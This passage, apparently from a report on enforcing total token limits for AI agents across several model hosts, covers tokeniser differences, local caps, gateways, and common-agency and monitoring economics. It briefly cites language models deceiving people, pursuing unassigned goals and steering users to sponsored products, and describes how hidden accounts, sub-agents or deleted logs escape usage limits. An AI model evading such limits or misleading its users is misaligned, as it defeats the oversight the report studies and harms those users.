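A shared key is an identifier that appears in two parties' records and shows that both describe the same agent or task. It is different from an API key. Without a shared key, the auditor can't tell whether the operator's 85 million includes the developer's 45 million or should be added to it.

She could try to match records by time and token count. That might work for one unusually large call, but if an operator's agents make thousands of similar calls an hour, many records would match. Comparing the text won't help if a host has deleted it or a broker has rewritten the prompt.

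An identifier must also distinguish between calls in different requests. Numbering the calls wouldn't be enough if every task had a "call 7". Du and colleagues took genuine records from one request and inserted them into another that used the same label for a call. In all 1,500 trials, the records passed every check that covered only their original setting. TokenProv rejected them because it also checked which request each call belonged to.

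Chan and colleagues distinguish identifiers that point to a particular agent from those that show only that some agent was involved. A booking site might use the second kind to decide whether to accept a request, but an auditor couldn't use it to add up one agent's usage.

A sub-agent needs an identifier that links it to the agent that started it. Without that link, it looks like a new agent that has used none of its allowance. A broker may also replace the operator's identifier with its own account at the host. The host can then see how much the broker's customers used in total, but not how much any one agent used.

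### Units that do not convert

Even a complete set of records without duplicates may contain token counts that can't meaningfully be added together. Each family of models has a tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens, and different tokenisers split the same text differently. Roberts, Han and Albanie (2026), in *How Long Is a Piece of String?*, compared ten tokenisers on eight kinds of text. The average number of characters per token varied by about 20–50% between tokenisers on most kinds of text, and by 100% on numbers and emojis.

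Aun, Liew and colleagues (2026), in *Token-as-a-Utility*, compared the token counts of 16 tokenisers on parallel sentences in 18 languages. For the same text, the highest count was 1.22 times the lowest in English, but more than five times the lowest in Tamil and Khmer. A limit of 100 million tokens therefore allows very different amounts of work depending on the agent's model and language.

A developer can also change how text is divided into tokens from one model to the next. Willison, in *Claude Token Counter, now with model comparisons*, quotes Anthropic's statement that the same input can produce up to 1.35 times as many tokens in Claude Opus 4.7 as before. Even a single model can build identical text from different tokens, so the count for the same answer can vary. *Tokenization Multiplicity Leads to Arbitrary Price Variation in LLM-as-a-service* (2025) gives an example in which one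 copy of an answer cost 7.7% more than another for this reason.

Such differences could reverse the conclusion in the example. Suppose the limit is measured in the developer's tokens, and the other two companies' tokenisers produce 1.35 times as many tokens as the developer's for the same text. Their 40 and 30 million tokens would then correspond to about 30 and 22 million of the developer's, bringing the total to 97 million, just within the limit.

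Some figures labelled "tokens" are not token counts. According to AWS's *How tokens are counted in Amazon Bedrock*, each output token from a version 4.8 Claude model uses 15 tokens of the customer's quota, so an agent that writes 2 million tokens uses 30 million tokens of quota. AWS estimates a customer's daily token count from its prices and notes that actual consumption varies.

Money is no better as a common unit, because hosts charge different prices for input, output and stored text. The user might pay a flat monthly fee for the research assistant, and then her bill would be the same whether the agent used 3 million tokens or 30 million.

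Computing time doesn't convert to tokens at a fixed rate either, as Aun and colleagues prove mathematically. To produce a token, a machine has to read the model's weights from memory, but one reading can serve many requests at once. Suppose each reading takes 10 units of computing time and each request adds 1 unit. Producing one token for each of ten requests then takes 20 units if the machine handles them together and 110 if it handles them separately, so a fixed rate would be wrong for at least one of these cases.

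Aun and colleagues show that no meter can give each request a figure that adds up with the others, does not depend on what other customers are doing at the time, and reflects the exact cost. Using published specifications for one model and graphics card, they calculated that an output token cost 22.5 times as much when the machine served a single request as when it served 70.

Sub-agents often add more units of measurement, since an agent can give simple subtasks to a smaller model with a different tokeniser. Brokers may sell credits instead of tokens. Du and colleagues also warn that a broker could bill for one model while sending calls to a cheaper one. An auditor who trusted the bill would then convert the tokens at the wrong rate.

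### Local caps as a substitute

Instead of adding up records, an operator might ask each host to enforce a local cap. If all three companies in the example set a cap of 100 million tokens, the agent could use 300 million without exceeding any of them. Local caps therefore guarantee a total limit only if they add up to no more than that limit.

Three equal caps of 33.3 million would meet this condition. The agent in the example would have to stop at 33.3 million each with the developer and the cloud provider. With its 30 million at the third company, it would use 96.6 million in total.

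The same caps would block an agent that had done nothing wrong, such as one that needs 45 million tokens at one host, 20 million at another and 15 million at the third. Its total of 80 million is well within the limit, yet it would have to stop 11.7 million tokens short at the first host. Caps of 50, 30 and 20 million would suit this agent, but its needs may change next month. Moving unused allowance between hosts during the month requires someone who knows how much is left at each, so combined records would again be needed.

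The guarantee also depends on a fixed list of accounts. If somebody opened a fourth account with its own cap of 33.3 million, the possible total would rise to about 133 million. Sub-agents can have the same effect when the cap applies to each agent. Twenty sub-agents capped at 10 million each could use 200 million in total. When a broker resells access, the host may apply one cap to all of the broker's customers, so an agent could use up the cap for everyone or be stopped by somebody else's usage.

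Even a single cloud provider can have several separate caps for the same model. Amazon Bedrock has two endpoints (addresses that accept calls), each with its own quotas, according to AWS's *Quotas for Amazon Bedrock*. AWS's *Quotas for the bedrock-runtime endpoint* adds that the endpoints count usage differently. One converts output tokens at a rate that depends on the model, while the other has separate limits for input and output.

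According to AWS's *Rate limits and quotas*, Anthropic manages the limits for Claude Platform on AWS outside AWS's quota system, and new customers get a limit for each workspace. An agent could therefore use Claude through several AWS products or workspaces without any one cap covering all its calls. Most of these caps are rate limits, so even together they don't set a monthly limit.

### Counting everything at the operator's gateway

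An operator could avoid many of these problems by sending every call through its own gateway, which counts tokens and refuses further calls once the agent reaches its limit. This works if the agent can't reach a model any other way, the gateway can count the unit the limit is set in, and only the operator needs proof that the limit was kept. A gateway may be enough for a company that runs an internal agent on two hosts to keep its own costs down.

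Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) write in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, that an organisation governing all the agents in a system can set and enforce rules for the whole system. Once its agents work with those of other organisations, it cannot control some failures. The report covers agent failures in general, but the same limit applies to counting tokens.

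In the example, the research assistant is outside the boundary. It uses its 30 million tokens inside the third company's system, and only the questions and answers pass through the gateway. The operator could replace the assistant with a model that it calls through its gateway, or persuade the third company to return a token count with every answer. It could also exclude the user's accounts from the limit, but then the limit it promises would no longer cover the agent's total usage.

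A gateway can't measure everything, even for calls that pass through it. It can't observe how many requests share a machine or how long each stage takes, so Aun and colleagues propose adding a second meter inside the host's software. The two meters must agree exactly on the number of tokens. An operator without such an arrangement has to accept the host's count of any hidden reasoning tokens.

An outside auditor also has to trust that the operator sent every call through the gateway and kept every entry. Suppose the operator counted all 115 million tokens, then deleted the third company's entries. The log would total 85 million and match the developer's and cloud provider's records, and the auditor wouldn't know there was a third company to ask.

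An honest operator can show the auditor every account it knows about, and each host can confirm the figures for the accounts it holds. But none of them can prove that the agent had no other account, so they cannot confirm that it stayed within the total limit.

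## Common-agency theory and AI agents with several principals

Economists studied the problem of partial records long before AI agents existed. A bank may not know how much a customer owes to other banks, or an insurer which other policies cover the same house. Common-agency theory covers cases where several parties separately try to influence one person or firm. Work on non-exclusive contracts covers sellers whose customer may also buy elsewhere, which is closer to the problem of a total limit on an AI agent.

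### One principal and one agent

In economics, an agent is a person or firm that acts for another party, and a **principal** is a party that has an agent act for it and tries to influence what the agent does. A principal-agent problem arises when their interests differ and the principal can't see everything the agent does. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) gives the example of a gold mine. A worker finds gold worth either $2,000 or $500, and working hard raises the chance of the larger find from one third to two thirds. His employer can't see how hard he works, so a fixed wage gives him no reason to work hard. A $100 bonus for the larger find is enough to make him work hard, and it raises the employer's expected profit from $1,000 to about $1,433.

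The bonus rewards the result because the employer can't observe the effort. The worker's pay therefore depends partly on luck, since he may work hard and still find little. If he dislikes risk, the employer has to pay him extra to accept it. Much of the theory of common agency depends on this extra cost.

### Several principals and the cost of influencing one agent

In *Common Agency*, Bernheim and Whinston (1986) extended the theory to situations in which several principals separately try to influence one agent, which they called **common agency**. In one of their examples, several levels of government tax the same firm. Each wants revenue and may also want the firm to pollute less, but none can directly observe what the firm does.

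Common agency can be delegated or intrinsic. It is delegated when the principals choose the same agent to act for them, as when several manufacturers sell through one broker. In 1972, brokers and similar agents handled over $85 billion of the $695 billion of wholesale trade in the United States. Common agency is intrinsic when the agent already has the right to make a decision that affects the principals. A firm taxed by several governments is an example, since none of them appointed it.

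In delegated common agency, an agent can usually accept one principal's offer and turn down another's, whereas a firm can't choose to pay only its state taxes. Economists also use this model to study lobbying. In *Reform for Sale* (Lefebvre and Martimort, 2023), several interest groups try to influence a policymaker whose effort makes a reform more likely.

In Bernheim and Whinston's model, all the principals announce at the same time what they will pay the agent for each possible outcome. The agent adds up the offers and then either takes an action or declines to participate. The action changes the probabilities of the outcomes. The principals see the outcome but not the action, and they pay what they offered for that outcome. They care only about their average profit, not about risk.

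Bernheim and Whinston first prove that in equilibrium, where no principal can gain by changing its offer alone, the principals together never pay more than necessary for the action they get. Suppose two manufacturers offer a broker payments that average $50 in total, and he responds by visiting ten shops. If a different set of payments averaging $40 would lead to the same ten visits, either manufacturer could change its own offer so that the two offers together matched the cheaper set. The broker would still visit ten shops and that manufacturer would save an average of $10, so the original offers can't be an equilibrium.

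This result concerns only how much the principals pay for an action. They might pay as little as possible for ten visits when twenty would have earned them more.

### When separate principals get the wrong action

Bernheim and Whinston compare the action the agent takes under separate offers with the one the principals would choose if they cooperated. They find that the two are the same if cooperating principals would lose nothing by being unable to observe the agent's effort. This is true in three cases: the agent is indifferent to risk, has no preference among the actions, or already prefers the action that is best for the principals as a group. Otherwise, separate offers generally lead to a worse action, with some exceptions when the agent has only a few actions to choose from.

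When the action is a level of effort, the agent tends to do too little. In equilibrium, each of four principals weighs a quarter of the gain from extra effort against the full extra cost of encouraging it. This is a form of **free riding**, in which each party contributes less because it also benefits from what others contribute. The proof relies on further conditions, chiefly that the agent dislikes risk and that encouraging more effort requires a larger gap between the rewards for good and bad outcomes.

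Later work supports the view that hidden effort causes the loss. In *Principal-Agent Problem with Common Agency without Communication*, Mastrolia and Ren (2018) model crop owners who rely on one beekeeper and can't see how his bees affect each crop. Effort and results change continuously over time in their model, whereas earlier models used separate steps. With two principals, separate and combined offers led to the same effort only in the "first-best" case, where the principals lose nothing because effort is hidden. In *Common Agency and Coordination*, Dixit, Grossman and Helpman assume complete information and show that separate principals can then reach an efficient outcome.

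Bernheim and Whinston also suggest a remedy in which the principals make their offers to a risk-neutral intermediary, and only the intermediary contracts with the agent. This can restore the cooperative result, but only if the principals can't also deal with the agent directly. Similarly, an operator's token-counting gateway works only if the AI agent can't bypass it.

### A formula for weaker incentives

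In *Power of Incentives in Private versus Public Organizations*, Dixit (1997) applied common agency to public bodies, which often answer to many principals. *Incentives for Effort* (2009), a set of university lecture notes, works through a simple version in which the agent has a separate task for each principal and receives a fixed salary plus a bonus for each unit of output.

Let p be the value of one unit to the principal who benefits from it, and let s be the total bonus the agent receives for that unit. If the principals set the bonus together, the best choice is

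s = p / (1 + αvk).

If n principals set their bonuses separately, the total becomes

s = p / (1 + nαvk).

Here α measures how much the agent dislikes risk, v measures how much luck affects the output, and k measures how quickly extra effort becomes unpleasant or costly.

Suppose a unit is worth 1 euro and αvk equals 1. A single principal, or four deciding together, would pay a bonus of 50 cents. Four principals deciding separately would pay only 20 cents in total. The agent's effort in this model is proportional to the bonus, so it would be 60% lower with four separate principals.

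With four principals in the model, the one that benefits from a task offers the agent 80 cents a unit, more than the 50 cents it would pay if it were the only principal. But each of the other three deducts 20 cents a unit, which leaves a total of 20 cents. They do this because discouraging effort on somebody else's task makes the job less of a burden. The agent then accepts a lower fixed salary, and the principal that made the deduction keeps the difference.

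According to *Incentives for Effort*, the loss disappears if no principal can see the others' outcomes, or if a rule forbids principals to base pay on those outcomes. The principals then can't make the deductions, and the bonus returns to 50 cents. So in this model, limiting what each principal sees strengthens the agent's incentives. *Incentives for Effort* adds that such information is hard to keep separate in practice, particularly in politics.

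This conclusion depends on the tasks being separate. None of the four principals loses anything when the agent does more work for the others. Lenders and insurers, by contrast, can lose money because of a customer's dealings with another company.

### Borrowing from one lender after another

A **non-exclusive contract** lets the customer make similar contracts with other sellers, and the first seller may not see the terms of those contracts. In *Sequential Banking* (1992), Bizer and DeMarzo studied a borrower who can go from one lender to the next. Each lender cares about the borrower's total debt, because a person who owes a lot keeps less of what she earns and has less reason to work hard.

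In an example with invented figures, a shopkeeper can borrow from two banks. Each offers one standard loan, on which she must repay 100,000 euros next year. Her shop will bring in 250,000 euros if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. Hard work raises the chance of success from 60% to 90%, but she dislikes it as much as losing 30,000 euros. She needs cash now, so a euro today is worth as much to her as 1.50 euros next year. The banks try to break even on average and charge nothing for the year's wait.

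1. The first bank expects her to work hard and lends her 90,000 euros, which is 90% of the promised repayment. If the shop succeeds, she will keep 150,000 euros. Hard work adds 45,000 euros to her expected income, which is more than enough to make it worthwhile.
2. She then visits the second bank. With both loans she would keep only 50,000 euros if the shop succeeded, so hard work would add just 15,000 euros to her expected income. The second bank sees that she will stop working hard and lends her only 60,000 euros.
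3. She takes the second loan anyway. The cash is worth 90,000 euros to her, while the loan lowers the value of what she expects from the shop by 75,000 euros.
4. The first bank now has a 60% chance of repayment. It lent 90,000 euros but can expect only 60,000 back. Being first in line for repayment doesn't help, since a failed shop leaves nothing to collect.
5. A first bank that expects all this will lend only 60,000 euros. The shopkeeper still gains by borrowing from both banks, so she receives 120,000 euros and owes 200,000.

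If a borrower could make a binding promise to borrow from only one bank, she would receive 90,000 euros and owe 100,000. The promise would be worth 30,000 euros to her, after counting the cash, her later income and the hard work. Without it, the interest rate rises from about 11% to 67%. Bizer and DeMarzo likewise found that the freedom to borrow again raises interest rates and debt.

The second bank in the example knew about the first loan, so it could set the right price, but this did not help the first bank. Had the second bank not known, it would also have lent 90,000 euros, and each bank would have lost 30,000 on average. A shared record of past loans, such as a credit registry, therefore protects the later lender more directly than the earlier one, which needs some way to restrict future loans.

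### Insurance from companies that see only their own policies

Pauly's 1974 article *Overinsurance and Public Provision of Insurance* considers insurers that can't observe a customer's total cover. Suppose a fire would cost a workshop owner 100,000 euros. She can spend 4,000 euros a year on precautions that cut the yearly chance of a fire from 20% to 10%.

An insurer sells her a policy that pays half the loss. If she has no other policy, a fire would still cost her 50,000 euros, so the precautions save her an average of 5,000 euros a year and she pays for them. The insurer faces a 10% chance of paying out 50,000 euros, so it breaks even with a premium of 5,000 euros.

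Now a second insurer, unaware of the first, sells her the same policy at the same price. Together the policies cover the whole loss, so she stops paying for precautions. Her average yearly cost falls from 14,000 euros (the premium, the precautions and the uninsured half of the loss) to 10,000 euros for the two premiums. The chance of a fire doubles, and each insurer pays out 10,000 euros a year on average for a premium of 5,000 euros.

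Insurers that expect customers to buy a second policy must charge 10,000 euros for each policy. A careful owner who wants only half cover then pays the higher price too, because an insurer can't tell her apart from somebody who will buy two. In Pauly's analysis, people buy too much insurance when insurers can't see a customer's total cover and so can't base the price on it.

Better records would help these insurers more than they helped the first bank. An insurer could write into the policy that it won't pay if other policies also cover the workshop, and then check the records when the owner makes a claim. But the bank has already handed over its money by the time the borrower takes out another loan.

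### Two ways to apply the theory to AI agents

An AI agent can be treated as the common agent of its developer, operator and user. The developer influences what it does through training, the operator and user influence it through instructions, and their aims may conflict. For example, a user wants a cheap flight, while the operator of her travel app may prefer an airline that pays it a commission.

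The theory can also be applied one level up, to an operator that buys from several model hosts. The operator is then the agent in the economic sense, and the hosts are the principals that try to influence how much it buys. They use prices instead of wages, which the theory also allows.

| Assumption | AI agent with a developer, an operator and a user | Operator that buys from several hosts |
|---|---|---|
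| The principals act separately | Mostly, but the developer acts first and the user last | Yes |
| The principals can't see what the agent does | True of the user and often of the developer; the operator can log the steps | Yes, beyond the calls each host receives |
| Every principal sees the outcome | No | No |
| The agent responds to the sum of all payments or prices | No, because nobody pays an AI agent | Yes |
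| The agent can turn down an offer | Only in the sense that a model may refuse a request | Yes |
| Dealings with one principal can harm another | Yes, when instructions conflict | Only in some cases, such as unpaid bills |

The main difficulty with treating the AI agent as the common agent is that its principals don't pay it. Bernheim and Whinston don't require the agent to be a person, and they say its choice could come from a complex organisation that no simple model of self-interest describes. But the choice must depend on the sum of what the principals offer. Their proof relies on one principal being able to cancel the others' offers and replace the total, and an operator can't cancel or replace a developer's training in this way.

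The bonus formula fits even less well. It describes an agent that cares only about pay, risk and effort, so it can't measure the harm from conflicting instructions. If an AI agent doesn't mind risk, α is zero and the bonus equals p however many principals there are, so the formula, taken literally, implies that extra principals do no harm.

Rauba and colleagues argue that principal-agent theory applies to an AI agent whenever the agent has private information and goals that differ from its principal's. As evidence of differing goals, they cite experiments in which language models deceived people or pursued aims that nobody had given them. In their model, one supervising agent hands out tasks to others. A supervisor sees a sub-agent's answer but not everything the sub-agent read to produce it, and may not see how many tokens that took. The model therefore describes sub-agents better than an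 agent with a developer, an operator and a user.

### What non-exclusive contracts predict for model hosts

An operator fits the economic theory much better than its AI agent does, because the operator has money, compares prices and can refuse a host's terms. The operator chooses its hosts, so this is delegated common agency. Bernheim and Whinston's assumption that every principal sees the outcome still fails, because each host sees only its own sales. The hosts are therefore closer to Pauly's insurers.

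Suppose two hosts want to discourage heavy use. Each charges 2 euros per million tokens for the first 50 million in a month and 4 euros per million after that. An operator whose agent needs 100 million tokens would pay 300 euros at one host. If it split the work equally between them, it would pay 200 euros and never reach the higher price. Each host can charge more as its own sales to the operator rise, but it cannot tell how many tokens the agent uses in total.

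An exclusive contract would prevent this, because one host's count would then cover all of the agent's consumption. But the operator would have to give up the other hosts' models and prices, and the host would still need a way to check that the operator was using no other host.

The comparison with lending and insurance is also weaker because the first bank or insurer loses money when its customer borrows more or buys more cover elsewhere. A host that has already collected payment for its tokens loses nothing when the operator buys more from a rival, except a sale it might have made itself. In that case, under the theory, the host has no reason to ask how much the operator buys in total.

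There are exceptions. A host that bills at the end of the month is lending to the operator, and the operator's debts to other hosts affect how likely it is to pay. A host might also have to pay for damage that an agent causes, or lose customers over it. In that case, if the risk of damage grows with the agent's total consumption, the host has a stake in what the agent does on rivals' models.

Whoever sets a total limit, such as a user or a regulator, usually has the clearest interest in it. That party sells no tokens and may have no contract with any of the hosts. It can't adjust the hosts' prices or refuse the next call the way a lender or an insurer could refuse a customer.

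A host can't take back tokens that an agent has used, just as the first bank couldn't take back its loan. Records that the hosts combine at the end of the month could support a penalty if the operator had agreed to one, but to stop the agent at the limit, each host would need to know the combined total before answering the next call.

### The dispute over agency theory and agency law

A related legal question is whether AI agents should be governed by agency law, which sets out the duties and liabilities that arise when one person acts for another. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) combines agency law with the economic theory. Kolt considers a user who tells an AI agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website. The user might want to know which methods the agent may use, when it must report back and whether it may hand tasks to other agents. People who hire brokers or managers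 have long faced the same questions. Kolt argues that economics helps to identify the problems, while the common law supplies principles for dealing with them.

He is more doubtful about the usual solutions. He writes that incentives, monitoring and enforcement might not work on AI agents because their decisions are hard to interpret and they act at great speed and scale. He therefore calls for new technical and legal infrastructure, including better visibility into what agents do.

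Lee (2025), in *AI Agents’ Shadow Principals*, concentrates on the developer. An AI agent is supposed to act for its user, but the companies that design and sell it have a lasting influence over its actions that the user can't easily see. Lee calls these companies shadow principals and argues that today's agency law doesn't deal with them adequately and should be adapted to cover them. Stocker and Lehr (2025), in *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI*, had used the same term a few months earlier for a wider group that includes advertisers. They think governing such agents will depend on measurement systems that can detect when an agent serves interests other than its user's.

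*AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, by Cheong, Hua and colleagues, argues against using agency law for AI agents. It points out that the law assumes one principal and one agent in each relationship, even in a chain of many people. An AI agent's behaviour depends on the company that trained the model, the host, the application developer and the user. None of these clearly fills the legal role of agent, and the user has no contract with most of the others.

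Cheong and colleagues also argue that the company behind a model both instructs it and shapes how it reasons, through training, which no employer can do to a human broker. As evidence that this can work against users, they cite tests of 23 language models, most of which recommended sponsored products over cheaper equivalents. Agency law allows an agent to serve several principals only if all of them give informed consent, and a user who doesn't know about the sponsor can't give it.

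Their other main objection is that threats don't work on software. A human agent who cheats a client risks losing money, reputation and sometimes freedom. An AI agent has none of these to lose, so the prospect of a lawsuit can't deter it. It is also hard to hold a company responsible instead, because many companies shape the agent and few leave evidence of what they contributed.

The two sides agree more than their titles suggest. Kolt and Lee both accept that existing tools fall short, and Cheong and colleagues want new legal rules that divide liability among the companies involved. They disagree mainly about whether agency law is a good place to start. The lack of a clear principal-agent pair seems a stronger objection than the lack of payment, because a court can order a company to pay for what its software did but must first decide which company is responsible.

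The objection that software can't be deterred is much weaker when the operator is the economic agent, because an operator that breaks a promised limit can lose customers, pay damages or lose its account with a host. These penalties all require somebody to discover the breach.

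## Incentives to monitor an agent and to share the findings

Discovering a breach costs money because somebody has to read logs, match invoices or hire an auditor. When several parties have an interest in the same agent, each may hope that another will do this work. Economists and political scientists have studied this kind of free riding among lenders, legislators and regulators. In their models, separate overseers sometimes check too little and sometimes too much, depending on what they can see of each other's work and whether one party's checks can replace another's or are useless without them.

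### Two customers who review the same logs

An invented example shows how free riding on monitoring works. Two business customers use the same research agent, and each reviews a random share of its logs. Call these shares p₁ and p₂. Both customers will read some of the same entries, so the share that at least one of them reads is

q = p₁ + p₂ − p₁p₂.

If each reads half the logs, together they cover three quarters.

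Suppose the reviews produce a total benefit of 2q, which the two customers share equally. The marginal cost of reading is p/(1 − p), which is low at first and becomes very high as p approaches 1. Each extra unit that one customer reads raises q by 1 − p, because it adds to q only where the other customer hasn't already read.

If the customers decide together, they keep reading until the joint benefit of a little more equals its cost:

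2(1 − p) = p/(1 − p).

Each then reads half the logs (p = 0.5), and they cover 75%. If they decide separately, each counts only its own half of the benefit:

1 − p = p/(1 − p).

Each customer now reads about 38%, and together they cover 62%. After costs, each gains 0.52, compared with 0.56 if they had decided jointly.

Customers wouldn't keep an informal promise to read half the logs, because if one did, the other would do best to read only a third, which would raise its own gain to 0.59. The gap between deciding together and deciding separately widens with more customers. Four customers sharing the same total benefit would cover 82% if they decided together and 60% if they decided separately.

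### Lenders who monitor jointly or separately

The formula for q comes from *Monitoring a Common Agent* (Khalil, Martimort and Parigi, 2005). In its model, two financiers each provide half the money for a project, and only the entrepreneur learns how much profit it makes. The financiers can ask for a payment and can also monitor, for example by hiring accountants and lawyers. Monitoring lets them verify and recover a share q of the profit, which they divide equally.

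Each financier commits in advance to a menu under which a smaller payment brings closer monitoring. An entrepreneur who made a high profit has more to lose from monitoring, so she prefers to pay more and be monitored less. Monitoring is therefore heaviest when the entrepreneur claims to have earned little.

Khalil and colleagues compare three arrangements. In the benchmark, the financiers merge and act as one. Let F(θ) be the chance that the profit is no higher than θ, and f(θ) the probability density at θ. The merged financiers choose q so that

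marginal cost of monitoring = (1 − F(θ)) / f(θ).

The right-hand side is the benefit of monitoring an entrepreneur who reports a profit of θ. Close monitoring at that level discourages entrepreneurs who earned more from reporting only θ. The merged financiers do some monitoring at every profit level except the highest.

Now suppose the financiers share one monitor and split its cost, but each sets its own payment. The condition becomes

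marginal cost of monitoring = 2(1 − F(θ)) / f(θ),

so they monitor more than the merged financiers would. Each gives up half of any recovered income to the other. But a financier that asks for less money and more monitoring also makes the entrepreneur look poorer, which leads the other financier to ask for less too. These two effects cancel out. What remains is that each financier pays only half the cost of extra monitoring, so both want too much of it. In equilibrium neither is fooled about the profit, and the entrepreneur and both financiers are worse off than under a merger.

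In the third arrangement, each financier chooses its own monitoring and can't see the other's. Both monitor less than they would with a shared monitor, and above some profit level they stop monitoring and take a fixed payment, as with a loan. A financier that monitors more still gives half of what it recovers to the other, but it now gets less in return because the other's effort rises by less than its own.

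But free riding doesn't always bring monitoring below the merged level. The third arrangement has many equilibria, because each financier's effort depends on what it expects from the other. In some, monitoring is below the merged level at every profit, if the distribution of profits meets a technical condition. In others, monitoring is above the merged level when profits are low and below it when they are high.

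A shared monitor is not always better for the financiers either. In a numerical example from the paper, the average profit is half a unit above the guaranteed minimum. If a unit is a million euros, merged financiers lose about €333,000 to monitoring costs and to income that the entrepreneur keeps. With a shared monitor and separate payments, they lose €375,000. With separate, unobserved monitoring, they lose less than €356,000 in one equilibrium where the minimum profit is close to zero, but about €500,000 in another where it is close to a million euros. A shared monitor checks too much and separate monitors often check too little, and either mistake can be the more expensive one.

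An operator that hides its agent's usage resembles an entrepreneur who hides profit, since both gain by reporting a low figure. This suggests that overseers should most closely monitor operators that report little usage. But monitoring in this model only moves money from the entrepreneur to the financiers. The size of the profit is fixed, so less monitoring saves society money. If checks on an AI agent also prevent damage, free riding does more harm than the model implies.

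### Too few audits when findings leak

The financiers in this model share the money they recover. Overseers can also share what they learn, and *Multiple Principals and Oversight of Bureaucratic Policy-Making* (Gailmard, 2009) examines how this affects their willingness to investigate. In its model, two legislative committees oversee a government agency's project. The committees see the project's cost, but only the agency knows how much of that cost it could have avoided. Either committee can pay for an audit that may reveal this amount, and both committees learn of any findings.

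Suppose an audit always succeeds, costs 60 and is worth 50 to each of two committees. Neither will pay for it alone, although together they would gain 40. If the cost fell to 40, one committee would pay and the other would benefit for free. At a cost of 120, the audit would not be worth having. The problem therefore arises only when the cost is between 50 and 100. Even then, it can disappear if the committee that pays gets something the other doesn't, such as favourable publicity worth 15.

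The two committees in Gailmard's model agree on policy, and both want the agency to do the project well and cheaply. They still audit too little because there are two of them. The missing audits also weaken the agency's incentives, because when the committees don't know how difficult the project is, their separate rewards get less effort from the agency than a single committee's would. This extra loss disappears when an audit reveals the difficulty.

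Better audits widen the range of costs at which the committees audit too little, and can even leave the committees worse off, as another invented example shows. Suppose the information is worth 100 to each committee, an audit costs 22, and each audit has a 60% chance of success. If one committee audits, a second audit raises the chance that at least one succeeds from 60% to 84%. That increase is worth 24 to the committee that pays for the second audit, which is more than the cost of 22, so both committees audit. Their joint gain is 168 minus 44, or 124.

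If better technology raises each audit's success rate to 70%, a second audit adds only 21 points. That is less than its cost of 22, so only one committee audits. The chance of learning the truth falls from 84% to 70%, and the joint gain falls to 118. A second audit would still be worthwhile for the two committees together, but neither has a reason to pay for it.

Creating committees that specialise in oversight can have a similar effect, because more of the value of their work comes from findings that everybody shares rather than benefits they keep to themselves. Gailmard suggests other remedies, including bargains between committees, long-term cooperation and enforcement by party leaders. He also notes that Congress greatly expanded its committee staff in 1946, possibly to make oversight easier for every committee.

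Unlike the findings of these committees, AI companies' findings mostly don't leak, so a model host rarely learns what a rival host has discovered about an operator. The free riding in this model would become a danger only if the companies began to share their findings. If every host received the results of every other host's investigations, the hosts might carry out fewer of them.

The effect would probably be small for token counts, because hosts have to produce these for billing anyway. It could be larger for work that hosts do only for oversight, such as grouping calls into sessions or reviewing suspicious text.

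### A survey of overseers in the US government

Evidence on divided oversight comes from the US Congress, where several committees often oversee the same agency. At one point 108 committees and subcommittees had jurisdiction over the Department of Homeland Security. In *Influencing the Bureaucracy*, Clinton, Lewis and Selin tested whether an agency with more overseers pays less attention to Congress. They surveyed officials who ran federal programmes in 2007 and 2008, when Democrats controlled Congress and the president was a Republican. Of the 6,690 officials surveyed, 2,225 (33%) answered at least some of the questions. These respondents came from 128 agencies and bureaus.

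The officials rated how much influence congressional committees and the White House had over policy in their agency. Clinton and colleagues subtracted one rating from the other to get a scale from −4, where Congress dominates completely, to +4, where the White House does. The officials also estimated how many committees actively oversaw their agency, choosing from ranges such as "1–2" and "3–4".

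Officials in agencies with more oversight committees reported relatively more influence for the White House. Moving up one range, from 1–2 committees to 3–4, was associated with a shift of 0.22 points towards the White House, nearly a third of a standard deviation. The standard error was 0.11, so the true effect could be much smaller or larger. Among officials in the same agency, the shift was only 0.07 to 0.09 points, about a tenth of a standard deviation. Both comparisons controlled for other factors, such as the officials' political views, and the comparison between agencies also controlled for the number of policy areas an agency handled.

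Clinton and colleagues found little sign that causation ran the other way, with committees becoming involved because the White House had gained influence. Officials who said White House involvement was growing did not report more committees, and committee jurisdictions change slowly.

The results fit Gailmard's model but don't test it directly, because the survey measured perceived influence rather than how many audits the committees carried out. Congress might also lose influence because its committees disagree or find it hard to coordinate. Nearly all of the 30 agencies for which the researchers could compare views had committees that would oppose a policy change in either direction. When the researchers tried to separate the effect of disagreement from the effect of the number of committees, the evidence pointed to the number, but they call it speculative.

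### Why several overseers can be better than one

Merging all the overseers would end free riding, but it would leave nobody to notice if the single overseer failed. One danger is capture, in which a company persuades or bribes its regulator to take its side. Laffont and Martimort showed in 1999 that separating regulators can help prevent capture, according to the literature review in *Coordination and the Provision of Incentives to a Common Regulated Firm* (Caro Burnett and Carrasco, 2011).

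One reason to divide oversight is that it can make bribery unprofitable. Suppose a firm gains 100,000 euros by hiding an overcharge, and a regulator who reports it earns a reward of 60,000 euros. The firm can afford to bribe one regulator to keep quiet. If two regulators could each discover and report the overcharge, the firm would have to pay at least 120,000 euros in total, which is more than it gains by hiding it. This protection fails if the regulators collude or if only one of them has access to the evidence.

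The same argument applies to usage records. A host earns money from every token an operator buys, so it may have a reason to overlook a broken limit. A second record makes it riskier for the host to do so. In the TokenProv tests, the operator's signed record exposed a call that the broker and the host had hidden.

Caro Burnett and Carrasco find another possible advantage of division in a model of two regulators and one firm. The firm's manager can work to lower the cost of a project, or can inflate the cost and pocket the difference, which they call self-dealing. The regulators set a target for the project's cost and monitor the firm to recover diverted money. In their main example, the share they recover is

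q = p₁p₂.

Under this formula, neither regulator recovers anything unless both monitor. By contrast, one of the two financiers could monitor without the other, and their checks partly overlapped.

The table applies the formulas from the main example to a firm whose F(θ)/f(θ) is 0.3. This ratio measures how much the regulators lose by not knowing the firm's costs. The ideal effort to cut costs is 1, and the net saving is effort minus the money diverted.

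| Arrangement | Share of diverted money recovered | Effort to cut costs | Money diverted | Net saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One regulator | 0 | 0.85 | 0.15 | 0.70 |
| Two regulators, fully coordinated | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| Two regulators, joint monitoring but separate payments | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Two regulators, separate monitoring and payments | 0.30 to 0.60 | 0.40 to 0.55 | 0 to 0.15 | 0.40 |

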